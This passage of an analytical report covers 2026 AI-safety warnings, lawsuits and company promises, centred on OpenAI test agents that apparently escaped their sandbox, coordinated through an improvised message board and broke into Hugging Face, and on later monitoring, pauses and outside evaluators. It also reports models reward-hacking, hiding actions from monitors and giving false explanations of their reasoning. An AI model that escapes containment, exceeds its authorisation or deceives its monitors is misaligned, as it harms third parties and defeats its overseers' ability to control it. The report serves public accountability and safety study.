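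| Figure weakened the plan it had shown investors | Dated versions of the plan, and the date the investors committed their money |
| Figure dismissed Gruendel for poor performance | Reviews and messages about his work from before the warnings |
| Ba preferred an unsafe model to a weak one | Messages about the release, and testimony from Ba and Musk |
| Ba dismissed Kim to stop the presentation | The invitation to the meeting, and the first record of a plan to dismiss him |

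The test data have become more important since Gruendel sued. In September 2026 Figure melted down most of its Figure 02 robots to protect details of their design, having replaced them with a newer model. No public evidence connects this with the lawsuit, but an expert who wanted to repeat the force test would now have fewer robots to use and might have to rely on Figure's records.

The public may still see little of this evidence. Judges can seal documents that contain trade secrets, and a company can settle before trial on terms that stop the employee from talking. Many employment contracts also send disputes to an arbitrator, as in Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams. An arbitrator can hear the same witnesses, but the hearings are usually closed to the public.

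A verdict in either case would decide whether the dismissal was lawful, not whether the product was safe. Gruendel could win even if a later test showed that the robot was less dangerous than he thought, as long as his belief was reasonable when he reported it. But if Figure convinced the jury that it would have dismissed him anyway, he could lose even if all his measurements were correct.

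## Warnings inside OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face

Gruendel and Kim both say they lost their jobs for warning that their employers' products might cause harm. Two OpenAI employees gave executives a similar warning about how the company tested its models, and within months models it was testing had attacked another company.

The attack took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. AI agents running on those models escaped OpenAI's isolated test environment and reached the internet. Starting on 11 July, without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

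### The employees' emails

On 29 September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) made public emails from two OpenAI employees. The employees wrote that they feared OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say OpenAI added no safeguards afterwards.

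The full article, which DT Next reprinted, also describes a longer series of complaints. Two employees said that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and had also asked about weaknesses in the kind of software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. The two employees said the company dismissed each question or acted on it too slowly. OpenAI staff said that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. The article does not name the executives who answered the emails.

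OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI takes any security report or concern seriously and has internal channels for safety issues. He said the company was still developing its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster". In the remarks the Times quoted, he neither denied the exchange nor explained the executives' answer.

The internal channels might not have helped, because the two employees had already reached people senior enough to act. Compliance reviews only who is making a decision and what information they are basing it on, so it could have closed the employees' case without anyone checking the monitoring.

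### What OpenAI admits its staff noticed

OpenAI's published account of the warning signs it missed is separate evidence from the emails. The emails were about a general weakness in testing, while the account covers traces of what particular agents were doing, which staff or software noticed in the weeks before the break-in.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving messages for one another in May, in an internal system that supplied them with software. OpenAI calls this an improvised message board. Some agents also got onto the internet without permission. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) adds an alert from late June, which the technical report describes.

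| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The published accounts mention no halt to the tests |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
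| 5 July | The security team opened an incident after the agents' activity had knocked out the software system | The team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests, and the next day they connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

People at OpenAI had therefore come across the message board at least twice by the end of June. Yet the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. Their repairs happened to erase it, and by 8 July the agents had built another. The first unauthorised internet access was on 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

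The decision of 27 June is easier to understand given that the agents were taking a hacking test. An alert about suspicious behaviour may have looked like the test working as intended. An engineer who knew that other agents had reached the internet in May would have had more reason to stop the test, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the on-call staff knew this.

OpenAI accepts some blame. It wrote in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The shorter account published the same day uses "should" instead of "could", which is a clearer admission, and lists weak escalation of early warning signs among the causes of the incident.

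The Times dated the employees' emails only to "months before", so it is unclear which of these signs had appeared by then. If the employees wrote in early spring, the message board did not exist yet, so the executives who answered them could not have known about it. If they wrote in June, some people at OpenAI had already seen agents get onto the internet, which makes the executives' answer look much worse. It is also unknown whether either employee was on the team that noticed the agents in May.

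### How strong the evidence is

The employees are anonymous and nobody has published the emails. Reporters read messages containing the warnings, but they may have relied on the employees' description of the executives' replies. Only the employees' word supports the claim that no safeguards followed. Sources also choose what to show reporters, and an unseen later message promising better monitoring would change the story. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article disclosed. The lawsuit is no reason to think its reporters misread an email, but OpenAI's critics and defenders will both bring it up.

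OpenAI itself has provided the best support for the employees' complaint about poor monitoring in tests, by confirming the substance of it for the tests that led to the break-in. The company already had software that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Before the break-in, it ran these monitors on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on those tests.

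People outside the company, who can speak under their own names, describe a similar reception. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron showed OpenAI a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. He says the report languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly, after which OpenAI fixed the flaw. Pusateri said OpenAI had taken immediate action on flaws that outside researchers reported, but Wardle's account of his own report contradicts this.

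None of these people saw how executives treated the two employees, so their experience is only indirect evidence. But it still makes the emails harder to dismiss as the complaint of two disgruntled people. So does the account of the five sources who told Reuters that warnings about other security weaknesses had reached OpenAI's executives and board.

Executives at a company of OpenAI's size presumably receive many warnings, most of which are not followed by an incident. A general complaint about monitoring stands out now because of what happened in July. To judge the executives fairly, outsiders would need to see the other warnings the executives received that spring and know how specific this one was.

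### Whether better monitoring would have prevented the break-in

OpenAI's own account supports the employees. In August, it wrote that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On 29 October, after replaying the agents' activity through its new monitors, it said the alert would have come more than 30 hours before the breach, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

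This claim is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident, using what it had learned about that behaviour. The replay therefore tests whether the software can find something its makers already know is there. The monitors available in the spring might have missed it. A fairer test would run those monitors on the same records.

An alert also prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it. For example, if monitoring would have flagged the agents nine times out of ten, but staff would have stopped the test after only one alert in three, the chance of preventing the break-in would have been 30 per cent. If staff had stopped the test after nine alerts in ten, the chance would have been 81 per cent. The events of 27 June suggest that the lower figure was closer to the truth at OpenAI that summer. If the employees proposed only more monitoring, their proposal would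 not have addressed how staff responded to alerts.

OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have because it wanted to know what the models could do at their most capable, and safeguards that block dangerous actions would have hidden that. When OpenAI later repeated the test using the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But this reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads what a model is doing, since it need not change the result. Monitoring takes computing power and engineers' time, and the executives' reported answer suggests they did not want to spend the time.

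On this evidence, the employees were right about the weakness. Fixing it would have improved OpenAI's chances of stopping the agents but would not have guaranteed success.

### Disclosure and the outside review

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It found evidence against its agents on 20 July and publicly took responsibility on 21 July. Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg that the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert that started the investigation. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

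OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it knew. Unusually, it also brought in outsiders to study how the agents had behaved: Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, often while recognising that it went beyond their task.

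The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which lasted two days, and invited them back when they raised questions about the data. It gave them more than a thousand complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they said these were often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

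OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the work. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admitted that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This worry affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

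The review's limited scope is a bigger obstacle than its redactions to learning who at OpenAI knew what. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's investigation of itself or OpenAI's planned repairs. It therefore could not establish why staff let the tests continue, and it neither confirms nor contradicts the employees' account of the emails. METR has since argued for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*.

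Two of the safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed had worked on investigating the break-in, as KJZZ reported.

### The pauses and the new monitoring

OpenAI paused training twice during the two months in which it was preparing or had just published its August findings. The first pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported this pause on 19 August. OpenAI held its largest planned training run for longer and had still not started it on 26 August. The break-in was part of the reason, but OpenAI also had early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework.

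OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. Software inspects the model's activity and passes anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, so they should stop a dangerous run within about an hour. The agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face in 13 hours, so this would have been soon enough to limit the damage if the software had detected them early.

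The new rule about false alarms is a bigger change than the new software. In June, on-call staff could let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now they would have to establish that the alert was harmless, and if they were unsure, the test would stop. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Monitoring takes considerable computing power, adding an estimated 20 per cent to what the monitored work uses.

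These rules apply once there is an alert about a model, but the two employees had warned that alerts were missing. An engineer who notices that some type of test isn't monitored would still have to persuade a manager or an executive to act, and OpenAI's account of its new procedures includes no deadline for responding to her.

The new safeguards soon failed. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI found other cases that it had missed when they happened. It then paused training and testing of its most capable models. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dated the escape to 2 September, while earlier press reports gave 20 September. If 2 September is right, OpenAI took about three weeks to announce a pause.

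OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had ended that pause on 1 October, resuming training with no internet access for its most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The delay to its next flagship model, announced in late November, was a separate decision.

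For three weeks in October, the public could not tell that OpenAI was training these models again. The company could also have announced a pause and kept training. Outside evaluators could check whether training had stopped if they had regular access, but so far they have confirmed little. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

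### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day before the article about the emails appeared, OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the company had planned to release the model publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

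This is the clearest case in 2026 of an internal finding that stopped a release at OpenAI. The action was also public, since customers expected a product and did not get it. It counts against the claim that the company always puts its release dates ahead of safety.

The researchers had some advantages over the two employees. They had test results about a particular model, which are harder to dispute than a complaint about how the company runs its tests. They also spoke up after the break-in, when OpenAI had already paused training and several authorities were asking questions. A second serious incident would have harmed the company far more than a late product. It is impossible to tell from one decision which of these persuaded the executives. If it was mainly the public attention, similar findings may be less persuasive once it fades.

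### Official inquiries

Members of Congress began asking questions within days of OpenAI's disclosure. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing, concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice the attack while it was happening. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, sent a list of questions, including whether OpenAI tested its models on a separate system that it did not monitor by default (Office of Rep. Casar).

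OpenAI answered on 31 August, largely by pointing to its published reports and the review by METR and Redwood Research. Casar (2026) called this insufficient in a letter two days later. He wrote that OpenAI had not released the agents' logs or said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission. He also asked about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, which OpenAI had not confirmed or denied in any document. He dismissed the outside review as six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators". His complaint is partly fair, because the visits were short and the scope was narrow, but the investigators did publish findings that embarrassed the company.

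After the Times published its article, 20 House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to Altman again on 29 October. They pointed out that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the two employees' warnings, and asked new questions to be answered by 13 November. They also asked the company to keep its pause in place until independent oversight existed, although according to OpenAI, training had resumed four weeks earlier.

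The omission matters because Casar's question about unmonitored tests was close to what the employees had written about. OpenAI had already admitted publicly that its monitors were not running on those tests. But Congress did not learn that staff had pointed out a weakness of this kind beforehand and that executives had chosen speed, which made the lapse a decision rather than an oversight. Whoever drafted the reply may not have known about the emails, but the executives who had answered them did.

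Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman in September to demand records about the agents' activity. He was also concerned about reported steps by OpenAI to limit independent accountability, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*.

A letter from a member of Congress is only a request, but a subpoena from a state attorney general legally requires a company to hand over information. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. California's, Rob Bonta, did so at the end of September, as part of a formal investigation he had announced earlier that month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company, and invited anyone with information to come forward. Pusateri told CBS News that OpenAI looked forward to providing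 information about the incident and the steps it had taken (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

The Federal Trade Commission is conducting a broader investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers over the dangers their technology may pose to consumers. Singh called it the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. A group of 15 states led by Iowa's attorney general is also seeking information from OpenAI about the break-in.

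The state investigators are the most likely to obtain the emails, including their dates and the names of the executives who replied. They could also ask for anything the late-May team wrote down and find out how far up the company it was passed. The public may have to wait for a lawsuit or a settlement to see any of it.

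## Resignations and collective warnings in 2026, and the promises that followed

The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring emailed executives privately, and outsiders learned of the emails only months later. Other staff spoke publicly. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face, 1,134 people who worked at frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

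### A letter that executives signed too

In the letter's central request, which SmarterX reproduces, the signatories asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, they argued that society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

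The signatories wanted the means to slow AI development later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that they were not seeking a pause, only the ability to have one if it became necessary. Some news reports made the request sound stronger than it was. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story published by 6abc, described signatories urging the government to slow AI development.

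The signatories came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories, as SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported on the day. A day later, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) gave a higher count, and the total eventually reached 1,386. Some signatories were people to whom a worried employee would normally take a safety report. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, two of Anthropic's co-founders, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory.

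Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, which was easy to do because the signatories had asked only the government to act. In a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said it believed the world would need to pace AI development "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to government-led work. It named no date, no level of capability that would trigger a slowdown, and no step it would take itself.

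There was a real reason to involve the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by carrying on, whatever the others do. An agreement could solve this, but two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they made one among themselves.

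### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, from 2026, at Anthropic. In posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". An Associated Press report published by Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), put the audience for his posts at 100 million people.

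The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* describes Coxon's posts. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by about 2030, and that executives who sound measured in the press express the same fear privately. He thought many of OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that the company felt obliged to win the race in case someone less careful did. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not decide on in its internal chat. He was hopeful about agreements between American laboratories, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

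An internal channel probably could not have dealt with this complaint. Coxon did not allege a breach of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A review like OpenAI's would not have helped either, because he objected that well-informed leaders had made the wrong decision.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied publicly the same day. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning systems far more intelligent than people. He did not think the company was on track to find one, though he said it was trying its best. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

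That figure is one researcher's judgement, and nobody can check it. But Hubinger's reply confirms Coxon's claim about what people inside the company believe, as do messages quoted in a New York Times report that The Irish Times published. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat. Another wrote that it was good that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

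Six people told the Times that some AI workers were privately urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked those staying in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage.

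### The lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October, the same week the company dismissed three safety researchers. He had led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each major launch, including the one for GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders rely on system cards to learn what tests a developer ran and what it found.

thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes the essay in which Robinson explained his decision. He admitted that resigning in protest had become "something of a cliché". Like other recent leavers, he thought the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", but he put less faith in specific rules or new laws and wrote that "we need to talk about culture". According to thezvi, Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction. His concerns are more ordinary ones about how the company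 works, which makes it harder to dismiss him as someone who would object to any powerful AI.

Robinson's criticism carries weight because his job let him compare what OpenAI knew before each launch with what it told the public. But in the quoted passages he does not identify a test that OpenAI skipped or a finding that it left out of a system card, so outsiders can treat his essay as an expert's judgement but cannot verify it as they could an allegation about a particular launch.

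A complaint about culture is harder for a company to answer than one about a missing test, which it can simply run. OpenAI's most concrete changes that autumn were to its rules. On 18 November it wrote that it now holds models back when it needs more time and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. Robinson would presumably want both changes, but a team that wants to launch quickly can still interpret "stronger evidence" loosely.

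### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been helping to build its own successors since about the summer, and progress had become drastically faster. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, which had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

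Amodei had thought that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now argued that an extra year or two would be valuable, since researchers could study deception and other misbehaviour in models that show it. He added that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and third-party evaluators confirm that they have done so, but it does not mean halting training.

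He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access". The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
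3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying it.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman said he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that this endorsed no particular policy. The second and third steps depend heavily on Washington. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown.

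### What METR may see

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. CNA published the Reuters report on the final terms as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

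Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, and METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture are off limits. METR has the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

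The exclusion of architecture could matter. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people cannot read, Anthropic's monitors might stop catching misbehaviour. Competitors would want to know about the design, but it would also explain why the monitors had failed. METR could report that the monitors were getting worse but might be unable to explain why.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that staff can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. This term attracted less attention than others, but it may be the most useful one for an employee with a safety concern. An engineer who thinks her manager has ignored a warning can tell someone outside the company without leaking anything, provided she avoids the excluded subjects. METR can then investigate using Anthropic's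 internal tools and publish what it finds.

This is close to what the 2024 "right to warn" letter called for from an independent expert organisation, but the letter also called for reports to be verifiably anonymous. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow it to interview staff in private. The published accounts of the agreement do not show whether Anthropic accepted this proposal. An employee may be less frank if her manager can learn who METR spoke to.

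Anthropic also chose its evaluator and could choose another. After the Hugging Face review, METR's team admitted to feeling pressure to soften its report. Researchers who have desks at Anthropic will probably feel some of the same pressure.

| What the company promised | Does it bind? | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | The promise was voluntary; the later agreement gives METR a right to publish | Six METR staff had access from October |
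| OpenAI: the same kind of evaluators | No; Altman made a public statement | METR and Redwood Research had tested its monitoring of agents for three weeks; OpenAI does not appear to have announced an agreement like Anthropic's |
| Both: a slower pace | No; neither attached a figure to the general promise | Each announced one delay to a future model |
| Amodei: coordination between companies and governments | No | Six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House; Amodei had outlined possible legislation |

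On 2 December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise of embedded evaluators had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He credited the companies with letting evaluators in, but thought they had not given the full access they promised because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

It is too early to measure the agreement's effect. According to its list of publications, METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, a year before the agreement, and it published a test of the company's monitoring systems in March 2026, so another review of an Anthropic report does not prove that the new access has achieved anything. Better evidence would be an account of an incident or a broken safety practice that Anthropic had not planned to disclose.

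### Calling for a slower pace while speeding up

On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's contribution to research.

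This shows how much Anthropic would have to slow down to keep its promise. It doesn't show that Anthropic broke the promise, because most of the faster progress came before Amodei wrote his first essay. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next frontier model. If the company stopped all progress for six weeks and worked at double speed for the other 46 weeks of a year, it would still make as much progress as it once made in 92 weeks. The actual delay would slow progress less than that, because it affects only one phase of one model's training.

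Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said this study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and had begun well before they arrived. Anthropic had redacted a lot, including exactly what was driving the speed-up, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but according to METR the redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. If Anthropic applies the October terms strictly, it should have less freedom to redact the embedded team's reports in this way, since architecture is only part of what makes research faster.

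### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had once made a stronger promise than any of these. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it committed not to release a model that tests had shown to be too risky until it had sufficient safeguards. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was under control. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, it replaced this with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against.

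Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If one careful developer stops and the rest continue, the world gets the same dangerous models at about the same time, and the careful developer has less influence over them. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one as its models were becoming powerful enough for it to apply.

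This was not the first change. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions, including the warning signs to test for, by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that the company had released a model with third-level protections without fully defining the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to a later revision.

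Anthropic could withdraw the September promise in the same way. It has less reason to, because letting in evaluators requires it to give up some secrecy but does not stop it from training models. Kaplan's argument about competitors therefore applies much less to evaluators than to a pause. But because the promise lets training continue, it also does less for the employees who wanted the company to stop.

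### What staff told Axios in November

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely offer their unreleased models to the public. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) describes the report in detail.

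The sources described two technical problems. The first is that more capable models are better at cheating to get the reward in reinforcement learning, even if that means getting around safety barriers. The second is declining monitorability, meaning that people are less able to follow a model's reasoning and actions well enough to catch misbehaviour. Developers had relied on reading the reasoning that models write out step by step, but the most advanced internal models now reveal less of it, and some give false explanations that satisfy the people checking them.

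Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third option was to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were and might put profit before safety.

Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. This is a good objection to the third option, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. The point about training also supports the employees who wanted it to stop. The spokesperson said Anthropic could slow down or hold back a model even to its own disadvantage, and cited a recent model whose pretraining it had delayed to strengthen security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's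 new safety requirements could slow releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* noted that the report contained no specific reply from executives to the charge about profits.

Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how common these doubts are at companies with thousands of employees. The July letter is better evidence of how many staff are concerned, but its signatories agreed to a much milder request. Nobody seems to have published a survey asking staff at either company whether they would release the next model, though the companies could easily run one and share the results with METR.

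Greg Casar, the congressman who had questioned OpenAI about the break-in, said Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act. OpenAI's staff are already free to speak to Congress, and a closed session could help those willing to describe an unreleased model to legislators but not to competitors.

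### Whether the staff moved the executives

The dates suggest that Coxon and his colleagues had some effect. Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation, in a week when staff were pressing executives for a pause. OpenAI had said in July that it expected to need pacing at some point, but by 12 September Altman was writing that "we need to pace the frontier".

But both men had said similar things earlier. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In July, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". When he endorsed Amodei's essay, he added that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.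 Anthropic had been building its system of outside evaluators since 2025. Before Coxon left, it had also paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions. However, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither is stopping".

Critics suspect that such warnings serve the people who give them. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think Anthropic's June proposal was "a genuine call to slow down", and some readers took the September essay for marketing before the company's stock market listing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of actions that seem to contradict the company's message, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and the withdrawn pledge. Amodei replied by citing decisions that had gone against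 Anthropic's interests, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting export controls. The company also let METR report, just before the listing, that Anthropic's speed had doubled, which a company interested only in its image would be unlikely to do.

The staff who wanted a pause got evaluators and short delays instead, which fit views the executives had already expressed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Most likely, the employees influenced when the companies acted and how publicly they committed themselves, while the executives decided what to offer. The Hugging Face break-in complicates even this explanation, because it alarmed both groups and Amodei named it as one of his two reasons.

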